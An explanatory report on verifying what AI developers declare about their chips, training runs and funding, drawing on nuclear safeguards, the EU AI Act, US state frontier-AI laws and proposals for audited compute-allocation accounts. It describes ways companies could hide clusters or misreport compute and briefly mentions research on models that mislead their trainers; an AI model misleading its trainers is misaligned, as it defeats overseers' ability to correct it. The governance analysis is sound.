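# Verifying frontier AI compute and financing beyond what developers declare

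## Declared and undeclared AI compute: the basic ideas

Compute verification means checking what AI developers and states report about their AI chips and the work those chips do. "Compute" covers the computing work used to train or run an AI model and the hardware that supplies it. Most monitoring, in force or proposed, starts from a declaration, in which a developer, cloud company or government tells a monitor which data centers it has, how many chips they hold and what it has trained on them. The monitor must then check whether the declaration is true and complete. Omissions are much harder to detect than false statements, because the monitor has no list of undeclared sites to check.

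### Why monitors look at compute

Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, takes very large computations. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and European and American laws set their compute thresholds in the same unit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the largest training runs of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that is now out of date. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that the compute used for frontier training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

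Training is the long computation that fits a model to its data. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. The same chips can do either, so a chip count measures computing capacity but not how it was used.

A bare count also misleads, because chips differ in speed. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI chip, that would have the same computing speed. Ten thousand chips that each run two and a half times as fast as an H100 make 25,000 H100-equivalents. That is a measure of speed, whereas FLOP measures a total, and time connects them:

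total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for a run lasting 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieves 40% of this peak, the total is roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

AI models need data, algorithms, staff and electricity as well as chips, but the UN board gives three reasons for checking chips. It argues that frontier AI requires compute, that large clusters are physical and so easier to observe than data or code, and that their capacity can be measured. Governments can also withhold chips, because chips, unlike algorithms, cannot be copied across a network. Production is concentrated in few companies, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board concedes that the power to withhold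 chips also makes compute politically contested, since some countries already enforce export controls on it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares chips with other AI inputs that an inspector might track. Electricity has too many other uses for an inspector to account for all of it, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Chips have fewer other uses than electricity and are easier to find than data or algorithms. They are also expensive. At $30,000 for an H100, the 2023 price the paper uses, 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, excluding buildings and power.

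The argument holds only for large-scale activities. Baker and colleagues consider only those that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because verifying smaller ones would mean intruding on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. Another reason is that verification methods often rely on sampling and approximation, so a small violation can be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

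### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it states everything that it should. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips in two data centers, and inspectors visit both and find all of them. An affiliate of the developer leases another 50,000 chips from a cloud company, and nobody declares them. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it omits a third of the developer's capacity. Inspecting the two declared sites more carefully would not reveal the missing chips. On the assumptions above, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, some fifteen times as much as the largest training runs of 2024.

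The leased chips in this example may sit in a well-known data center run by the cloud company, but the monitor doesn't know that the developer is using them. Whether the omission breaks a rule depends on how the rule defines the developer's chips. If it covers only hardware that the developer owns, the declaration of 100,000 chips is legally complete even though it omits the 50,000 leased chips.

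### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues base their framework on this distinction. They start from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs. They assume that every organization that owns or uses large amounts of AI compute must declare its clusters (groups of chips under one controller) and what it does with them. A verifier must then confirm four claims.

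| Subgoal | Claim to confirm | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses took place as reported | A developer reports one training run and performs another |
| 1.B | Declared uses have the properties that the rules require | A developer honestly reports training data that include prohibited biological sequences |
| 2.A | Known clusters do no large-scale work beyond what their operators reported | Part of a declared cluster trains an unreported model |
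| 2.B | No large undeclared cluster exists | An affiliate leases 50,000 chips that nobody declares |

Subgoal 1.A covers correctness in the strict sense. Subgoal 1.B covers a developer who truthfully reports activity that breaks the rules, perhaps hoping that nobody will read the report closely. The other two subgoals concern completeness. Subgoal 2.A covers unreported work on known chips, and 2.B covers unreported chips. These may be in secret buildings, in undeclared clusters inside known data centers, or spread across many locations under the control of a single entity.

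The four claims together cover every case. If all declared large-scale uses comply and no undeclared ones exist, then every large-scale use complies. But a party that wants to cheat needs only one gap and will pick the widest. If inspectors would catch a violation of 1.A, 1.B or 2.A nine times in ten but a violation of 2.B only twice in ten, the regime would catch a well-informed cheat about twice in ten, and spending money to raise the other three rates would achieve almost nothing.

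Baker and colleagues note that a cheat could combine a little unreported work in declared clusters with a little undeclared hardware, keeping each below the size that triggers scrutiny. They propose a buffer to address this. If the rules prohibit undeclared use of 10,000 chips, the verifier looks for anything above 5,000 in each category, because two amounts below 5,000 cannot add up to 10,000.

2.A and 2.B need different kinds of methods. For known clusters, inspectors can use compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work accounts for all the work the chips could have done. This requires a known set of chips. For unknown clusters, Baker and colleagues turn to tracking chips from the factory onward, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programs and interviews the most readily available options, but are unsure how effective they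 would be. They expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it does more to describe what a verification regime would need than to show that one would work.

### Financing as a goal or as evidence

None of the four subgoals concerns who pays. Baker and colleagues would have organizations declare the clusters they own, but they say their options do not necessarily cover rules about AI companies' ownership structures, though some of the methods could help there. A verifier could confirm all four claims without learning which parent company, investor or lender provided the $3 billion.

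Financial intelligence is one of the ten detection methods that Wasil and colleagues list. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and governments would compare the payments with customs records. The aim is still to find a data center or a training run, with the payments as evidence. Wasil and colleagues name shell companies as the obvious way to evade this method.

When a rule limits what anyone may compute, it makes sense to treat finance only as evidence, because a prohibited training run is prohibited whoever funds it. Finance matters more directly when a rule depends on whose chips they are, as the definition of a cluster does in the framework of Baker and colleagues. Ten companies that lease 500 chips each all stay below a threshold in the thousands, but if one parent controls all ten, they hold an undeclared cluster of 5,000. Physically inspecting the chips cannot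 reveal the common parent, though contracts, share registers and payment records might. Subgoal 2.B therefore sometimes depends on corporate and financial facts, although no subgoal names them. Financial records can also identify funders who have no control over the chips, such as a bank that lends money for a data center but does not choose what runs there.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

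Nuclear inspectors met the problem of completeness decades earlier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of declarations, accounts and inspections meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The model agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), rests on bookkeeping. The book inventory of an area is the last physical count plus all recorded changes since. The physical inventory is what measurement finds there now. The central figure is the difference:

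material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. Its book inventory is 550 kilograms. If inspectors measure only 547, they will want to know whether the missing three kilograms reflect error, loss or theft. If the same state also keeps 100 kilograms at a secret plant, that material appears in neither the book inventory nor the measured one, so the difference is still three kilograms. The method is good at detecting material missing from a declared stock, but it can't detect a stock that was never declared.

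The agreements gave the agency the right and duty to see that safeguards applied to *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. The negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspection to what the state reported. In practice, though, inspectors spent two decades checking declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. According to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, this approach assumed that most states lacked the resources to build nuclear capabilities apart from their declared facilities, and that others would readily detect any attempt.

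After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a clandestine nuclear weapons program in Iraq, even though the country had a safeguards agreement in force. According to an IAEA account of the inspections, the press had speculated for years, but there was little hard information. National sources held what there was, and they then passed sanitized versions to the inspectors.

In North Korea soon afterwards, the agency's own verification work did turn up an anomaly that cast doubt on the country's initial declaration. Satellite images from a member state then pointed to two undeclared sites. (Arms-control specialists use the term "national technical means" for satellites and other intelligence methods that need no permission from the inspected state.) The agency requested access in 1993, North Korea did not grant it, and the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. Without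 access, the inspectors could not determine whether the declaration was complete, even though they knew where to look.

The IAEA sorted its reforms by legal basis. Existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and use satellite imagery. It needed new authority to get information about, and access to, every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste. The agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which provides that authority, in May 1997. According to an IAEA publication, the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

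The Protocol first widens what a state must declare. The text in the NPT Briefing Book covers every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, the manufacture of certain sensitive equipment, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. States report exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm what the exporter reported, which gives it two independent records of the same sale.

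Funding matters at one point in the Protocol, the duty to declare fuel-cycle research. A state must report research that it funds, authorizes or controls, wherever that research takes place. For the most sensitive kinds of private research on its territory, such as enrichment, it must only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency. Public money thus helps determine how strong the duty is, but the Protocol gives inspectors no general right to trace that money. They may examine relevant production and shipping records. The American statute on these inspections, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, excludes financial data other than production data unless the Protocol requires them.

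Inspectors also gained more access. They can normally visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They visit selectively, to check that nothing undeclared is present or to settle a question about "correctness and completeness", and the Protocol bars them from mechanically checking every entry.

The agency may also name a place that appears in no declaration and take environmental samples there to look for traces of nuclear work. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists this power among the Protocol's additions. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors only if the sample results do not resolve the question. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means. Sampling over wide areas needs separate approval from the board.

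All this binds only states that agree to it. An IAEA factsheet counted 141 with a Protocol in force on 31 March 2023.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Some of the nuclear system carries over well to AI compute. Safeguards agreements use a unit called the "effective kilogram", which puts nuclear materials of different usefulness on one scale, much as the H100-equivalent does for chips. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 20% count as 100 × 0.2² = 4 effective kilograms. Chips should also be easier to count than uranium because they are separate items, while much nuclear material comes as powder, liquid or gas, which is always measured with some error.

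Verification of AI compute has no good equivalent to the environmental sampling used in nuclear safeguards. Enrichment and reprocessing can leave particles that remain after the equipment is gone. A training run draws power and gives off heat while it lasts, then leaves a file that its owner can copy or move. Even when a data center is in full operation, outside observers can learn little about what it is computing. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" between locating such a site and determining how its operator uses it.

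The hidden cluster needed for a given AI capability also gets smaller each year, because manufacturers produce more and faster chips and developers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall by half every year or two. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime is likely to hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They propose focusing verification on the newest capabilities, so that others have time to prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than that of nuclear safeguards, and it means that any threshold for what a developer must declare needs regular revision.

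The main difference is that a developer can use chips without possessing them. A safeguards agreement sets the point at which responsibility for a uranium shipment passes from the exporting state to the importing state, and both keep a record, but leasing computing capacity involves no shipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-center capacity in other jurisdictions to escape checks that rely on the location of chips or on tracing their delivery. In the affiliate example, the 50,000 chips may never leave the country where the cloud company installed them, in which case the developer's home state would have no import to record.

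## What European and American laws require developers to report

If the developer in the earlier example did business in Europe and California, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI would require it to report its 100,000 chips in two data centers or the 50,000 that an affiliate leases. Both laws base their duties on models rather than hardware, as do the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027. The strictest duties apply to developers that train a model with more compute than a fixed threshold, and most of what they must then disclose concerns the model's risks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, did require reports on large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

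### How developers calculate training compute

Because the thresholds are in FLOP, a developer has to work out the total for each model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the standard formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

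6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ that the American states use. A model of this size crosses the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion.

Some real models fall in the same gap. Rahman lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure its developers reported, and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 alone would not have brought OpenAI under California's law, although another model might have.

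The formula covers only the main training run. California, New York and Illinois also count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer must add the compute used for these. Outsiders can rarely do the calculation because many companies keep parameter and token counts secret. A monitor with hardware records could instead estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 104 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

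### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes.

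The provider, the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that its model does not belong in the category, according to the summary in the Commission's *Article 52*. Notice can come before training ends because developers allocate compute in advance and so can tell early that a run will be large enough, as explained in *Recital 112*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the act's explanatory text. The notification must contain the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition, according to SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*. In practice, the provider must submit evidence about that one model but not an inventory of its other runs or its chips.

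Once the Commission knows that a model exists, it can also designate it without waiting for a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include training compute, which the Commission may infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. Spending can therefore help show how large a model is, but the Commission doesn't need to establish who paid.

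Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. Under Annex XI of the act, this includes the compute used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. A large computation in a short time needs a lot of power, so these figures could be checked against each other if the energy consumption were measured. But a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute, and that estimate will agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is false.

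The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, including through access to its source code, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed obligations for high-risk AI systems, which belong to a different part of the act. The Commission's powers are strong enough to check whether a declaration is correct, but weaker for checking whether it is complete, because the Commission can request documents only from a provider it already knows about.

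### Executive Order 14110 and the unfinished American rule

The American order required more information about hardware. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if they trained primarily on biological sequence data, and describe how they protected the models. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

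The order set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in a single data center networked at more than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would reach that threshold. Such a cluster, running at 40% of its peak, would reach the order's 10²⁶ FLOP training threshold in about 29 days.

Even this rule would have missed much of the capacity in the running example. If the developer divided its 100,000 chips equally between its two data centers, each cluster would have had half the reportable capacity. The 50,000 leased chips would also have fallen short. For a larger leased cluster, the duty to report possession pointed to the cloud company that held the machines, which might not have told the government who was using them. (The order dealt separately with identifying the foreign customers of cloud companies.)

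In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. Companies that had passed a threshold, or planned to within six months, would have notified the bureau and then answered its questions. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for models and 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the quarterly reports never began.

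### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

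Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Training compute determines whether a developer must publish a report, but the developer never has to publish the compute figure or send it to the state.

Large frontier developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of incident. Every three months by default, these developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of such risks from models they use internally. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule itself, while New York and Illinois require the state's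 agreement.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but only from large frontier developers. Nobody in the state government routinely checks which companies have crossed 10²⁶ operations. The law does require the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions and recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with the aim of making the definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

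New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. It also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is the person or body that ultimately controls or profits from a company, even if its records name someone else as the owner. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers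 only owners of 50% or more, so many listed companies will have no one to name. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The amendment also changed how New York decides which developers are large. Under the original test, described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a developer was large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a revenue test replaced it. A new company with no sales that raised $2 billion from investors and spent $300 million of it on training a frontier model would no longer count as large, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would therefore not have to file an ownership statement with New York, even though all its money came from investors.

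Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as modeled largely on the California and New York laws, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main addition is that it requires large developers to be audited every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

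Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy.

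Whether this amounts to verification depends on the claim. Auditors check whether a company has met its duties to publish a framework and transparency reports, assess risks and send summaries to the state. An auditor who reads internal records could well notice a frontier model the company had left out of its risk assessments. But the act does not tell auditors to count chips or reconcile training runs with available capacity, and a company that has never acknowledged training a frontier model will not have hired an auditor. The ownership statement, which Illinois requires from January 2027, falls outside the section that auditors check.

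### Capacity, rented compute and funding

The table compares the four laws with the revoked order. "Counted" means that operations on rented chips count towards a model's total, but the developer does not have to report that it rented them.

| Law | Who declares | Main trigger | Who can check | Total capacity | Rented compute | Sources of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model provider | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | European Commission | No | Counted | No |
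| California SB 53 | Developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney general, by civil action | No | Counted | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | No | Counted | Large owners only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | As in California | Annual auditor from 2028; state agency; attorney general | No | Counted | Large owners only |
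| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developer, or holder of a large cluster | More than 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological data), or 10²⁰ operations per second | Commerce Department | Only for each large cluster | Holder reports a large cluster | No |

A developer that trains a single model partly on its own chips and partly on rented ones must count both towards the threshold, but it does not have to add up the compute used for separate models. The 150,000 chips in the running example could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak, enough for thirteen models like the one calculated above. None of the thirteen would be a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. Each would exceed the EU threshold, but the Commission would receive thirteen notifications about models and no figure for the chips.

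The ownership lists in New York and Illinois are the only entries in the last column, and they identify owners rather than funders. They would not include a fund with 4% of a private developer, a bank that lends the developer $3 billion for chips, or a cloud company that supplies the chips on credit. The lists could still reveal common control. A regulator who saw that two developers had the same majority owner would have a reason to look at their computing capacity together, but would have to get the capacity figures from another source.

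### Models that never leave the company

A developer can train a powerful model and use it only internally, for example to write code or run experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds three gaps after examining how such models are treated under EU, California and New York laws and under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025.

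California and New York require developers to review risks before they use a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper think the EU act probably covers most internal use, because a company that builds a model into a working system for itself is putting that system into service. They also think the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not cover research that speeds up commercial products. They describe key boundaries as untested.

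A second gap is timing. Companies can change an internal model every day because no customers need a stable version. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, yet the company may not have to disclose anything new if it judged each modification too small to matter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ties new assessments to changes in capability, but the provider still judges whether a change is material.

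The remaining gap most directly affects completeness. Once a company releases a model, users, researchers and competitors can examine it, and regulators learn about it even if the developer reports nothing. An internal model produces no such evidence. Under the EU code, a detailed report on a model's capabilities is due only when the provider places the model on the market. For an internal model, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety processes. New York's disclosure statement helps the state identify developers but does not list the systems they run.

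The federal bill would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and the model itself from a developer. These powers may not help, because whether a developer is covered depends on facts that officials can't compel anyone to disclose until they know the developer is covered. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without detection unless an employee spoke out or the company eventually released the model. California protects some employees who speak out from retaliation. The protections specific to the new law cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not extend to an engineer who runs the data center.

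This analysis of legal texts includes no case of a company concealing a model, so it cannot show how often the gaps matter. It also predates Illinois's audit requirement. An auditor with access to internal records could narrow the second and third gaps, but only once a year and only for developers the law already covers.

### The case for narrow and for wider reporting

A single training threshold is easy to administer. A developer can calculate its total from numbers it already has, and small companies can tell quickly that the law does not apply to them. The California legislature cites the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Wider reporting also costs the state money. Kwon and Casper observe that governments would have to build up secure facilities and expert staff to check detailed information safely.

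Trade secrets are the more serious objection. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their models and methods, and that reports could leak through security breaches or public-records laws. The states respond by exempting reports on internal risks from public-records laws, accepting summaries and allowing redactions. Hardware reports would need similar protection, because competitors can infer a company's plans from the size of a new cluster, and a government file with the location of every large cluster would be useful to spies and saboteurs.

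Supporters of wider reporting can point to industries that have faced the same difficulty. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which submit trial protocols before testing starts. They also note that regulators can verify a mechanical measure, such as the total compute a company uses for inference, more easily than a company's description of its own risks. But such a measure may track danger poorly, because a company that answers millions of harmless questions also uses a great deal of compute.

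Reporting total capacity can help regulators even if chip counts do not measure danger. A regulator that learns only that a developer trained a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no reason to ask about anything else. If it also knows that the developer's chips could have performed 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the period, it can ask about the other 92%. That capacity may well have been used to serve customers. A developer could still leave out a leased cluster, but a false total would give auditors and whistleblowers a specific statement to contradict. The trade-secret objection is weaker here because chip totals reveal less about a company's methods than the code and training data that the federal bill would let officials request.

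New York may be able to require such a report without a new statute. The office that administers the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation if it determines they would promote safety and transparency. The text does not mention chips, leases or lenders, and a developer could argue in court that an inventory of its hardware goes beyond what the legislature intended.

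## Audited accounts of how a company uses its compute

An inventory of the kind New York might require would show how much compute a company has, but not how the company uses it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), researchers Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed regular accounts of compute use. AI companies would log every job they run, publish the share of compute that each kind of work takes, and let an outside auditor check the figures. Dean and Larsen call the scheme "verified compute allocation disclosures", or VCAD.

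Proponents of audited compute accounts want to slow AI development, which they call pacing. They fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Using chips to run experiments or train stronger models brings this closer, while using them to answer customers' questions mostly does not. A company could therefore slow down without switching off any chips by moving them from research to serving customers, but its competitors would want proof that it had done so.

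### From a log to published shares

The unit of account is the GPU-hour, one AI chip working for one hour. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours to account for every two weeks. For each research job, the log would give the owner, the type of chip, the time window, and the code and datasets. It would also link the job to any AI agent that started it and to any agents or other jobs that the job started. Without these links, an auditor could mistake an agent's research for ordinary internal use of a model.

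For inference, the log would record the account that made the request, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It would also include transcripts unless the company has promised the customer not to retain them, in which case an auditor would have less evidence about what that customer was doing.

The company would then convert the hours on its different chips to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. The result still measures chip time rather than operations, so an hour at 20% of a chip's peak speed counts as much as an hour at 40%.

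Next, AI tools and human reviewers would classify the company's uses of compute. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, including safety work that has this side effect. Typical examples are experiments on algorithms, generating training data, and training itself. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but say the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its "non-capabilities" compute to greatly improve its models. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. A study of how models mislead their trainers might also show how to train them better, so under the broad definition it would compete with ordinary product research for the same limited share of compute. A narrower definition would exempt such studies, but it would also let other teams pass off capabilities work as safety research.

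Last, the company estimates how much of its compute stood idle, counting spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in service. The accounts should then balance:

available GPU-hours = logged GPU-hours + idle GPU-hours

An auditor can look for unlogged work by comparing a company's total compute with the sum of its logged work and idle time, much as nuclear accountants compare a book inventory with a physical one to find missing material. If the company measures idle time separately, unlogged work will leave a gap between the two figures. If it calculates idle time by subtracting logged work from the total, the figures will always match, and any unlogged work will be counted as idle time.

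The next table shows Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure beside the alternative they propose.

| Use of compute | Sample disclosure | Paced alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards (classifiers that watch for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

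The first two rows make up the capabilities allocation, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customer use that feeds training is included because a model can learn from its own answers to customers. The freed compute goes to the next three rows, each of which grows about 2.7 times. The company would need customers for the extra capacity, or part of it would be idle.

Readers can also infer little about the pace of capabilities work from shares unless they know the company's total compute. Suppose a company cuts its capabilities allocation from 66% to 20% while its stock of chips keeps growing. Once it has 3.3 times as many chips, it will be doing as much capabilities work as before the cut. If its stock doubled every six months, the rate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates for frontier training compute, this would take about ten months, and the company could truthfully report 20% throughout.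 Dean and Larsen's list of what a report should contain does not include total compute.

In a version of the proposal posted on the group's blog a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up a more durable regime. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

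The same group's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) included a cruder option, a temporary pause during which companies might have to spend all their compute on inference. This would be easier to audit, since any training job would break the rule and nobody would need to sort research into two kinds. But it would also stop the safety research that the later proposal tries to expand.

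In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also favor moving resources away from risky research, but they are less sure that the time has come. They would first set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and move resources only once a company passes one. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They do want governments and the public to see more of how companies automate their research, and a company could publish how it divides its compute without accepting any cap.

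### Publication and audit

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Besides the shares, it would explain how the company and its auditor arrived at them, give the ratios used to convert between types of chip, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 "non-capabilities" research projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses.

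Sampling in this way is efficient against large misclassified projects. If a project takes a fraction p of the compute in the category, and each draw is independent, the chance that it appears at least once among 30 draws is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

A project that takes 10% of the category has about a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. In the paced example, a company with 100,000 chips would have 11,000 in the category, so such a project would use 1,100. A project that takes 1% has only a 26% chance, though a long-running one could be drawn in a later report, with a new draw every two weeks. Readers would still have to recognize capabilities research from a description the company had written.

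False reports need a penalty too. Dean and Larsen would first add the disclosure to the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it as soon as possible into a company's financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation, where misreporting would carry more liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for them. But they concede that executives could still lie, and that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

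In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an essay from the same group, Lifland (2026) says auditors must check that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company is not using other compute they can't see. He thinks nearly every pacing proposal would require auditors to verify a company's chip inventory as well as its allocation. Ideally, he would give auditors government support.

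He also argues that such audits are useful even to people who don't want a cap on research. One rule might require approval before each large training run, and another might require a delay before a company uses a new model internally. A company could break either rule on chips that nobody monitors, so an inspector would need an account of all its compute. The argument is sound, but it makes every such rule depend on the second half of the audit, for which the proposal offers far fewer tools than for the first. Logs can help an auditor reconstruct what happened on known chips, and technical proofs of workloads may one day make the logs harder to falsify, but neither helps with a cluster that isn't logged.

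### Rented chips and external compute

The log is meant to cover all the compute a company uses, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The proposal goes further than current laws, which count rented compute only towards the total for a single model.

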